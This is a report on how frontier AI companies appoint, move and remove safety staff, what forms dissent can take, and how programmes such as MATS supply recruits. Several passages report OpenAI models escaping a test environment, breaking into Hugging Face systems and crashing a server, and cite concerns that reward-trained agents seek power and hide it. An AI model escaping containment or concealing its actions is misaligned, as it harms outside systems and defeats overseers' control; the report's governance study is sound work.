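# Who Hires AI Safety Staff, and Whether Outside Appointment Would Produce More Dissent

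## What safety staff do and what counts as dissent

AI safety staff work for an AI company to find, measure or reduce the dangers of its own models. Their best-known employers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do frontier development, which means building and training the most capable AI models of the day. These companies recruit and pay the safety staff, and can move or dismiss them. Auditors and aircraft inspectors have long worked under similar arrangements. In all these jobs, it is unclear whether people picked by the company will object when they should, and whether people picked by someone else would object more often. Any answer depends on what the job involves, since most safety staff have no formal say over whether a model is released.

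### Kinds of safety work

Alignment researchers try to get a model to do what its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. They set up situations in which a model could deceive or sabotage and see whether it does, and they study the inside of the network for the mechanisms behind its behaviour. Their work can also speed up the AI development they are afraid of. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a careers-advice nonprofit, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers widely count it as an alignment technique, but it has arguably sped up the whole field by making models more useful.

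Capability testers try to find out what a model could do for someone intent on harm. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for severe risks, they test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request and give it the best tools available. They treat the score as a minimum, because someone may later find a way to get more from the same model. They start with automated tests, which have thresholds set in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a dangerous level. Deeper studies can follow, with outside experts or laboratory trials. A model rated "High" significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model rated "Critical" creates a new route to severe harm, and the company needs safeguards while it is still developing the model.

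Other staff build those safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run automated monitors over its traffic, ban abusive accounts and check the identity of customers who want fuller access. Security engineers guard against theft of the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. The testing nonprofit METR compared the published safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found safeguards of this kind in all twelve. Nine companies gave conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

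Finally, a few senior people read the test results and advise on release. A safety employee may also want to oppose an earlier decision, about a model that no customer has seen. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes containing models during research, then testing their alignment and watching them closely once the company's own staff use them, and only then protecting against misuse by the public.

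### Who can delay a release and who only advises

Researchers, testers and safeguards engineers produce findings, but neither OpenAI's rules nor Anthropic's give them a vote. Their findings can still delay work. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its Astra model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, its first model with that rating, and so had to strengthen the safeguards. The month before, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

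OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises on model releases but cannot block them. It reviews the reports on each model and recommends release, more testing or better safeguards. "Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, then decides. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses the chair, and can act without the group, which in OpenAI's wording has no ability to "filibuster". The company started rewriting the framework that sets these rules in August 2026. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, but refers readers to the older framework for how it makes deployment decisions.

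The real power to stop a product at OpenAI lies above the safety staff, with the board. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported when the company restructured. Under the terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee's chair was to be on the controlling nonprofit's board and, within a year, not on the company's. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told the Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was illusory, since there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

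Anthropic relies more on a single employee. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for catastrophic risk, in-house experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, then make the final decision on the report and on any deployment that follows from it. On a plain reading, both must approve a release, so the officer can hold one up. If the case for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk (the argument that the model adds little to the danger that rivals' models already create), the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees outside the management, must also approve the report. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an external review and approve the choice of reviewer, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic 2026).

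### The parts of an appointment

Someone with the power to stop a release may still lose their job for using it. Appointment authority, the power over who holds a post, has at least six parts: nominating candidates, screening them, approving one, setting the pay, reassigning the person or their work, and removing them. Different people can hold different parts.

Halden, an invented company, needs a head of capability testing. A professional society of AI testers nominates four people. Halden's research managers interview them and pass two. A committee of outside directors approves one of them, a biologist called Lind. The finance chief sets Lind's salary and yearly grant of shares. The chief scientist decides which tests Lind's team runs, and the chief executive can dismiss Lind after informing the committee.

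Halden's managers struck off two candidates before any director saw their names, and one of them may have been the candidate the managers would have found most difficult. Lind would still look independent in a press release, because outsiders made the nomination and gave the approval. Suppose Lind refuses to clear a model in March. In April the chief scientist can give the biology tests to another team, so the next model goes to a different tester. The directors have nothing to vote on, because nobody has fired Lind.

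A company can reorganize safety work without meaning to punish anyone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed, with the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither account involves dismissals. Both sides agree that the work is now divided by subject among senior people in existing teams, and a rule covering only hiring and firing would not have applied to that change.

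A proposal to have outsiders appoint safety staff is incomplete unless it specifies which powers over hiring and removal they would get. If outsiders only nominate candidates, the company can still reject anyone it dislikes. An outside veto on removal wouldn't change who applies, though it could make staff the company hired in the usual way much harder to intimidate.

### The ladder of dissent

Dissent means opposing a decision by one's employer at some personal sacrifice, even a small one. It can be divided into five levels.

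The mildest form of dissent is to object in a meeting or in written comments, which risks some goodwill. At Anthropic, such comments can reach beyond management, because the company collects internal feedback on each Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must pass it to the board and the trust along with their decision.

The next form of dissent is refusing to sign off. Few people have sign-off authority, but Anthropic's officer does. A member of OpenAI's advisory group can argue that the safeguards are inadequate, but leadership can release the model anyway. An engineer can decline to do a piece of work, but a manager can give it to somebody else.

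The third rung is bypassing the executives and taking a concern to the board. Anthropic promises staff a way to report breaches of its policy, anonymously if they like, with protection from retaliation and quarterly updates to the board. If the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of its framework or how the company carries it out. These channels suit an employee who believes the company broke its own rules much better than one who thinks the company followed rules that are too lax, because the latter has no breach to report.

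The fourth kind of dissent is speaking publicly, either while still in the job or after leaving it. Contracts matter a great deal here. According to 80,000 Hours, until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or even mentioning the agreement. It stopped after a public outcry. Anthropic now promises not to use such clauses to keep people from raising safety concerns.

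Resignation in protest is the strongest form of dissent. The person gives up salary, future shares and access to the models, and the company loses any objections they would have raised had they stayed. Leaving for a better offer is not dissent, and a resignation without a stated reason is hard for outsiders to classify.

Some forms of dissent demand more of staff than others, but that is a poor guide to how well they work. Withholding one signature may delay a model when ten resignations would not. 80,000 Hours lists internal complaints, whistleblowing and resignation as options for worried staff, but thinks that in many cases they would make no difference or could backfire. Journalists hear about resignations and public statements, while an argument that a safety team won in a meeting leaves little record. A public count of dissent therefore mostly includes cases in which the quieter methods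 failed or nobody tried them.

### Fearing AI and opposing its development

At these companies, the people most afraid of AI are often not the ones who object to building it. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic and puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, while Jacob Coxon, who shares the fear, resigned in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

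A person can believe that AI is very dangerous without believing that this particular company should not be building it. The usual argument for this position is that powerful AI is coming whether or not one company takes part. If a careful company stops, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the strongest models and its influence over everybody else. Anthropic makes almost the same argument in the introduction to its policy. Critics reply that nearly every job at a frontier company speeds up the race, that a company in a race will keep finding reasons to continue, and that on a common-sense view a person should not do harmful work just because somebody else would do it otherwise. Much of the disagreement depends on facts that nobody can check in advance, such as whether rivals would slow down if one leader did.

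In this report, an accepter is a qualified researcher who thinks the company's frontier development is justified, however dangerous they believe AI to be, and an objector is one who thinks the company should not be doing it, or not at its present pace. The distinction depends on what they think this company should do now, given how its rivals are behaving, so someone can want the whole industry to slow down and still be an accepter. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the chief executives of frontier companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. OpenAI quotes its chief scientist's call for "extreme caution" and wants global standards for when development should slow or stop, while continuing its own development.

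Not all objectors stay outside the companies. 80,000 Hours tells readers that they may be able to reduce risk in some safety roles even if the company as a whole is making things more dangerous. Someone who believes this about a company could take a safety job there to reduce the risk, though they would probably have to satisfy interviewers who ask about the company's mission.

A willing dissenter is someone who would dissent if they judged a decision unsafe. This takes courage, which both accepters and objectors may have or lack. Some accepters would refuse to sign and lose their jobs over it, while some objectors would disapprove of everything but say nothing because they need the salary.

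### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that believers chosen by the company will object too rarely. Most applicants have already accepted frontier development, and the company then chooses among them. Once hired, they work with colleagues who share the company's outlook, and their pay rewards staying. 80,000 Hours warns about both influences. Some of the people it consulted feared that staff would change their minds because of the people around them rather than because of good arguments. It also warns that some employees stay after they think they should leave because of the pay, which people in the industry call "golden handcuffs".

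The rival hypothesis is that people who join a company because they believe in its safety mission are the most likely to object when the company betrays it. They know what the company promised, and many could earn a good living elsewhere. An outsider with no attachment to the promise may treat the post as just a job. 80,000 Hours describes how employees can become part of a company's "conscience" and cites the safety-focused staff who resigned from OpenAI in spring 2024.

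A little arithmetic shows why both can sound right. For a decision that really is unsafe, the chance that a given employee dissents is

P(dissent) = P(judges it unsafe) × P(acts, having judged it unsafe).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accepter recognises half of such decisions as unsafe and acts on 40% of those, which gives a dissent rate of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. An objector recognises 80% but, expecting nothing better from the company, acts on only 20% of those, which gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The objector then dissents less often despite recognising more decisions as unsafe. If the objector acted on 30% instead, the rate would be 0.24, higher than the accepter's. Advocates of the first hypothesis tend to focus on recognising unsafe decisions, while advocates of the second usually focus on willingness to act.

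Staff also need to see a promise as broken to feel betrayed, and companies revise their promises. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the think tank GovAI. In its February 2026 rewrite, the company separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following those recommendations on its own. An employee who had joined because of the first version might see this as a betrayal, but one who accepts the argument from competition, as most accepters do, might see it as a sensible correction and have no objection.

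If the first hypothesis is right, outside nomination or approval should increase dissent, provided the outsiders choose different people. If the second is right, it could reduce dissent by filling the posts with people who have less invested in the promise. Both could also be right about different levels of dissent, if believers argue in every meeting but almost never withhold a signature.

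## Who appoints and removes heads of safety at AI companies

In an ordinary corporation, the board picks and supervises the chief executive, and managers hire everybody else. Anthropic describes this default in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* before explaining how its own structure differs. OpenAI and Anthropic both depart from it at the top, where a nonprofit controls OpenAI and a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. But managers at both companies, and at their main rivals, still seem to choose the heads of safety and have the power to move or dismiss them.

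The table shows who appoints and removes heads of safety as of early December 2026, based on what companies and reporters have made public. "Management by default" means no known published rule takes the decision away from the company's managers.

| Company and post | Holder | Reports to | Who appoints | Who can move or remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, head of safety | Saachi Jain | Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety (as of July 2026) | Management by default | Management by default |
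| OpenAI, head of preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro, announced February 2026; current status unclear | Not public since the July 2026 reorganization | Management; the chief executive announced the choice | Management by default |
| OpenAI, Safety Advisory Group | Current members not public | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive or designee, for one-year terms | Chief executive can decline to reappoint; rule for mid-term removal not public |
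| OpenAI, chair of the Safety and Security Committee | Zico Kolter | Nonprofit board | Presumably the nonprofit board; rule not public | Presumably the nonprofit board; rule not public |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Officer | Jared Kaplan, named October 2024 | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Google DeepMind, AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg, as of 2025 | Not public | Management by default | Management by default |
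| Meta, senior safety posts | Unclear | Unclear | Management by default | Management by default |
| xAI, senior safety posts | Unclear | Unclear | Management by default | Management by default |

### The head of preparedness at OpenAI

OpenAI's head of preparedness leads its testing for catastrophic risks, and the company has filled the post three times since late 2023. The first head was Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning, which aims to make models more capable. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him and had stepped down by April 2025.

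In May 2024, five senior employees, including Mądry, joined a new safety committee of OpenAI's board. Eleven months later, only two of the five, the head of security and the chief scientist, still held the same or similar roles, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness in December 2025, at a salary of up to $555,000. The person would lead the technical strategy and execution of the Preparedness Framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). In February 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that the job had gone to Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate" and promised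 that the two would make changes across the company. Scandinaro wrote of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and of having little time.

Scandinaro was an outside hire in the sense of coming from a competitor, which had a more cautious reputation. But the move was still from one frontier company to another, and Scandinaro fits the description of an accepter, somebody who fears AI a good deal and is willing to work where people build it. The hiring company's managers advertised the post, compared the candidates and made the choice, so they controlled both the screening and the approval.

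There is no public evidence that OpenAI moved Mądry because he had objected to something. But even if he had objected, no published rule would have required anyone outside management to approve the move.

### The reorganization of July 2026

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024, after Lilian Weng. When Heidecke left in July 2026, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title was expanded to vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent one. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, based this account on reporting by Wired and counted the change as the second merger of safety into research in less than two years.

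Heidecke was one of several people to leave OpenAI. Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* reports that Joshua Achiam led the Mission Alignment team until OpenAI dissolved it in February 2026, then became chief futurist, and resigned four days before the news about Heidecke. Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, also left in July. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left by mid-August after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

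There is a reasonable case for putting safety under research. Safety staff who work beside the people training a model learn about it earlier, and can change how it is trained instead of complaining at the end. OpenAI gave a similar reason for an earlier reorganization in 2024, when it wanted closer connections between its research, safety and policy teams. The teams also passed to someone who knew the subject, since Glaese already led alignment work.

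The drawback is that objections now go to a manager who is also responsible for research progress. If a tester wants to pause a training run for two weeks, Glaese has to weigh the tester's concern against a delay to work Glaese also oversees. If Glaese decides against the tester, the disagreement may never reach anyone whose only job is safety. A separate head of safety would at least have argued the case to the chief executive before being overruled.

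In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, and OpenAI said the team still existed. The dispute was partly about the same thing. In the original version of an article for The Next Web, Constantin wrote that no single team now had the whole picture of catastrophic risk, and noted that the change had come weeks after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment. OpenAI had described the change as streamlining ahead of a share offering. A day later, The Next Web added OpenAI's denial to the article and conceded that it should have asked for comment first. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

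Both sides agree on how OpenAI now divides the work, but not on whether people who cover separate subjects and report to the same boss are a team. For dissent, it matters more whether anyone still has the job of adding up the risks across subjects and telling the chief executive when the total is too high. That person could be Jain, whom OpenAI's spokesperson called "our head of safety", without the word "interim". The statement did not mention a head of preparedness, although OpenAI had filled that post only six months earlier.

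### The board committee above the safety staff

When OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, several of the members were in effect overseeing themselves. Altman was one of the four directors leading it, and the five senior employees on it included the heads of preparedness, safety systems and alignment science (OpenAI, 2024). In September, *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) announced an independent committee chaired by Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were the chief executive of Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. Altman was no longer a member, and OpenAI declined to tell a reporter why.

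The new committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its safety concerns. Its powers became clearer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit and can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security. Kolter may attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

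The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had formally requested delays twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026) reports this testimony. The campaign group regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public but found the testimony encouraging. Kolter's account does not identify the models or explain why the committee wanted them delayed, so it is hard to judge how much the delays hurt OpenAI.

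The memorandum doesn't specify how the committee's members are chosen. It refers instead to a board resolution of September 2024, which Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish. The members are directors of the nonprofit, and a board would normally fill its own committees.

The nonprofit's board formally controls the company because it alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, but the two boards have had almost the same members. Until September 2026 Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who recently joined both boards, run businesses that are important enough as OpenAI customers to appear on its website. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their duty to the mission from the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

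### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and was a senior adviser at the US government's centre for AI standards. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would join the boards of both the Foundation and the company, but according to the Foundation's announcement, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment appears to fulfil OpenAI's promise to have a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, about seven weeks before the deadline.

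In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and warned that these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He gives two reasons. Once AI can do all of AI research, better AI means more and better researchers, and he thinks six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the previous decade. Companies also train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which may lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk acceptable.

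Christiano's appointment suggests that companies do not always choose comfortable overseers. He says publicly that OpenAI is not doing enough, and the Foundation praised him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. He is also a former employee who believes that OpenAI could greatly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". He wants developers to slow down "as necessary", and wrote that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices in particular. This evidence is too weak to call him an objector, but he seems plausibly willing to dissent, and he shares the power to halt a release.

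As far as outsiders can tell, Kolter has no say in who tests the models. OpenAI's testers send their results to the Safety Advisory Group, and the company's leadership then briefs the committee. Before the committee meets, people appointed by management decide which tests to run, which results are alarming and what to pass on. The directors can ask for more information, and Kolter's testimony shows that they do, but they have to know what to ask about.

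One example of the difficulty is from July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain recounts that on 27 June OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed the cyber evaluations three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. A power to block releases would not have helped much because the model was still in testing, but the committee's wider remit over development might have.

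One remedy would be to give the committee its own technical staff. The memorandum allows for this by requiring the company to lend the nonprofit, free of charge, the employees and other resources the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. But the campaign group found no public sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company, even though the nonprofit had hired people for its grantmaking. The committee's members oversee the company part-time.

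In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The assessors don't work for OpenAI, so its managers cannot reassign them to another project after a bad result. But the arrangement is a pilot, and OpenAI's own employees still do the routine testing.

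### Anthropic's officer and its trust

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can withhold an approval that a release needs, which OpenAI's head of safety apparently cannot do. The governance section of Anthropic's scaling policy calls the officer "a designated member of staff" but does not specify who designates them, for how long, or who can remove them. In October 2024 the job passed from Sam McCandlish to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. Both men are co-founders of the company.

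Besides approving models, the officer interprets the policy where it is unclear, checks that it has enough resources, reviews major contracts against it, and receives reports of breaches. The officer and the chief executive also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. An officer who found a rule inconvenient could therefore interpret it loosely or propose a new one.

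Anthropic has stricter independence rules for outsiders. Nobody who works on an external review of its risk reports may have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there. The reviewing organization should also have reasons to be candid, and its income should not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with it. A co-founder with shares would not meet these rules. But a chief executive would find it much harder to push aside a co-founder than a newly hired compliance manager, and staff would take a founder's refusal to approve a release seriously. The disadvantage is that the founder's wealth depends on the company whose releases he may have to delay.

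Anthropic protects staff who report breaches, but that protection does not obviously cover an officer who refuses to approve a model that breaks no rule. The policy has no separate protection for that refusal.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can't directly appoint Anthropic's head of safety. Its five members have no financial stake in the company, and they hold a special class of shares that lets the trust elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would choose one of five directors at first and three later. When Vas Narasimhan joined the board in 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority of its seven directors. According to Anthropic, the trust can also remove the directors it selects, and it advises the board and the leadership.

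The trust has no published powers of appointment beyond selecting directors and approving external reviewers. It does not appoint the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the head of any research team. If the officer refused to approve a model and the chief executive named a more agreeable officer the next day, the trustees could complain to the directors. If the directors did nothing, the trustees could replace those they had selected, and the new majority could overrule the chief executive or find another one. This would work eventually, but it is so drastic that trustees would probably keep it for a crisis. It would also take too long to settle a disagreement over one model's safeguards.

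It is also uncertain how secure the trust is. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Since that essay was written, the trust has chosen most of the board, and stockholders have evidently allowed it. This is some evidence that the trust is not powerless, but it doesn't settle what stockholders could do if the trust's directors blocked a very profitable release.

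### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Much less is public about the other three companies, and none of them has a body above its managers like OpenAI's nonprofit or Anthropic's trust. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. The February 2025 version of DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* makes internal councils responsible for the response when a model reaches a warning threshold. One is the AGI Safety Council, which DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg was leading in 2025. The councils' members work for Google, though they may well argue hard about a model.

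At Meta and xAI, the board could in principle protect a safety post from the chief executive, but the chief executive decides who is on the board. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls a majority of the shareholders' votes, so he could vote out a director who sided with a dismissed head of safety. Elon Musk has similar control over xAI.

### What the law says about safety posts

California's SB 53 requires large frontier AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 to comply with that law and the EU's Code of Practice, so it is a fair guide to what a company thinks it has to disclose about responsibility. The document makes two legal entities, one American and one Irish, responsible for compliance, with the Irish entity's board overseeing it for EU purposes. For further detail, it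 refers readers to the same appendix of the Preparedness Framework that lets the chief executive decide who sits on the Safety Advisory Group.

The head of safety systems and the head of preparedness are among those who may propose changes to the framework, along with the general counsel and the company's executives. OpenAI's legal department then runs the process, and important changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board. These rules do not restrict who can hold those posts or who can remove the people in them.

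SB 53 limits removal in one respect, by forbidding developers to retaliate against employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public safety. A head of safety who is fired for making such a report to the state's attorney general has a legal claim. Someone who argues in a meeting that a lawful release is unwise is in a weaker position. So is someone whose team shrinks in a reorganization a few months after they make a report, since they would have to prove the two were connected.

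Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice commit to defining who is responsible for systemic risks at each level of the organization and to giving those people adequate resources. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, so they did not govern any of the appointments described here.

Under SB 53, a developer faces penalties for breaking its own published framework, as Not For Private Gain points out. A company could therefore make a promise about appointments enforceable by including it in its framework, such as a promise that only the independent directors may dismiss the head of safety. It would give up a freedom that its competitors kept, which may be why the idea has little appeal.

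Charity law has brought state officials closest to influencing a safety appointment. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state and used that role to negotiate over OpenAI's restructuring. The resulting memorandum names Kolter as the first chair of the Safety and Security Committee under the new structure and bars the chair from sitting on the company's board. OpenAI must also give the attorney general advance notice of any important change to the committee's authority. The attorney general has no vote on who succeeds Kolter, and the memorandum does not cover the appointment of anyone who tests the models.

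## How the AI safety community trains and supplies recruits

Managers at AI companies choose their own safety staff, often from candidates whom other people have already trained and vetted. A handful of nonprofits do much of this work. The largest is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months. By January 2026, 446 people had gone through it, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview with MATS's co-executive director, Ryan Kidd. Some of the researchers work at the companies that later hire the newcomers, so a company can influence who gets a safety job before anyone applies.

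### From a first course to a job

The route usually starts with a reading group, an online course or career advice from an organization such as 80,000 Hours. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, runs some of the best-known courses, and MATS found the five participants in its pilot through an early version of one of these courses. Kidd advises applicants to take a BlueDot course because some mentors expect them to know the field's main ideas. An applicant who has never heard of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to hide different goals, may do badly with a mentor who studies it.

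Recruits next take short programmes. ARENA teaches technical skills, while SPAR, ERA and several others give beginners a research project. MATS then provides a mentor, an office, money for computing and a research question. Fellows try to produce a paper, and about three-quarters stay for another six months or more. They leave with published work and a senior researcher who can recommend them.

Kidd thinks it is very hard to get a safety job without a reference from someone the employer trusts. Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size every year, by Kidd's account, but hiring managers told MATS that they struggled to find good enough candidates. MATS alumni also value its endorsement. MATS reports that of the 123 alumni who answered a 2025 survey, 32 credited the program with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with giving them professional connections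 and 21 with a mentor's reference. Successful alumni were probably more likely to answer.

### How MATS chooses its fellows

MATS selects fellows through what it calls a "chain of trust". Its staff pick advisers, the advisers rate people who want to be mentors, and the mentors pick the fellows. For winter 2024–25 it had 12 advisers, from nonprofits, think tanks, grantmakers and the safety teams of AI companies, and 87 would-be mentors. It generally accepted anyone with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10. It also took some people rated between 5 and 7 to broaden the research, partly in case the advisers were biased.

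At first MATS kept the advisers anonymous so they could be candid. A reader objected that outsiders could not check a chain of trust without names, and MATS then named ten of the twelve. Two of the ten, Ethan Perez of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, worked for frontier companies. Advisers had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored their ratings of themselves.

The programme has grown a lot since then. It had 63 fellows and 20 mentors in the winter of 2023–24, according to MATS, and 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. It has also put a central screening stage in front of the mentors, which MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* describes. A language model rejected applicants who clearly fell short and graded the rest. The top 600 or so could then apply to particular mentors, who ranked them, and about 120 got offers. For the largely experimental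 "empirical" track, the formula was

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

MATS multiplied the research-skills score, which made up half of an applicant's total, by 1.0 if their experience was directly relevant to the projects they wanted, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. Suppose two applicants would each get 80 out of 100 on everything before this adjustment, but one has worked on AI safety and the other on aircraft inspection, which counts as distant. The first would total 80 and the second 64, and even a perfect research score would only raise the second to 70. The adjustment is reasonable if relevant experience predicts good work in a twelve-week project, but it also makes MATS less likely to admit people who learned to check other people's work in a different field.

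Applications rose from 1,184 for summer 2024 to 2,210 for summer 2026, an increase of about 37% a year. In late 2025, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reported a roughly twentyfold rise over three years. That rise fits these figures only if most of the growth came before 2024.

MATS does not appear to publish how many of its mentors work at frontier companies, but such mentors are prominent in the "megastream", a large group of mentors who share one application. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, Anthropic runs an opening session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows try out ideas for about a week and list their preferences, and whoever pitched a project becomes its main mentor. MATS tells applicants that people in the megastream often end up at Anthropic, Redwood or OpenAI. MATS's *Google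 DeepMind* describes a London group led by Google DeepMind researchers. Nanda alone has worked with about 60 fellows.

A mentor from one of these companies may be choosing a future colleague. Over three months, the mentor also sees how the fellow handles disagreement, which is hard to judge in an hour-long interview. Some mentors will like a fellow who tells them their project is misconceived, and others will recommend someone easier to work with. There is no public evidence on which is more common.

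### Where the graduates work

MATS reports that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that 10% co-founded start-ups in the field that are still active. Kidd gave the same 80% for all 446 fellows and said it includes independent researchers who live on grants. More than 200 alumni work at a group of employers that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, the think tank RAND and several nonprofits. That total combines companies, governments and nonprofits, so it gives little indication of how many graduates the frontier companies hire.

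### Fellowships that companies run themselves

Anthropic has published a clearer figure for its own programme, saying that more than 35% of past fellows went on to join the company full-time. The programme began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people and has taken more than 200 since early 2025. If the rate holds for all of them, about 70 have become employees. As in the megastream, Anthropic's researchers pitch the projects and fellows choose among them. Kidd believed that the programme admitted about 2% of applicants, compared with roughly 7% of those who completed the whole MATS application.

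OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship for outside researchers in April. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), the announcement came hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams. Fellows have OpenAI mentors but no access to its internal systems. The first group finishes in February 2027, so it is too early to know how many will join the company. Google DeepMind's safety researchers mentor MATS fellows and also hire directly. Farquhar and Shah (2026) announced several vacancies in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* and wrote that they were not looking for any one "type" of person.

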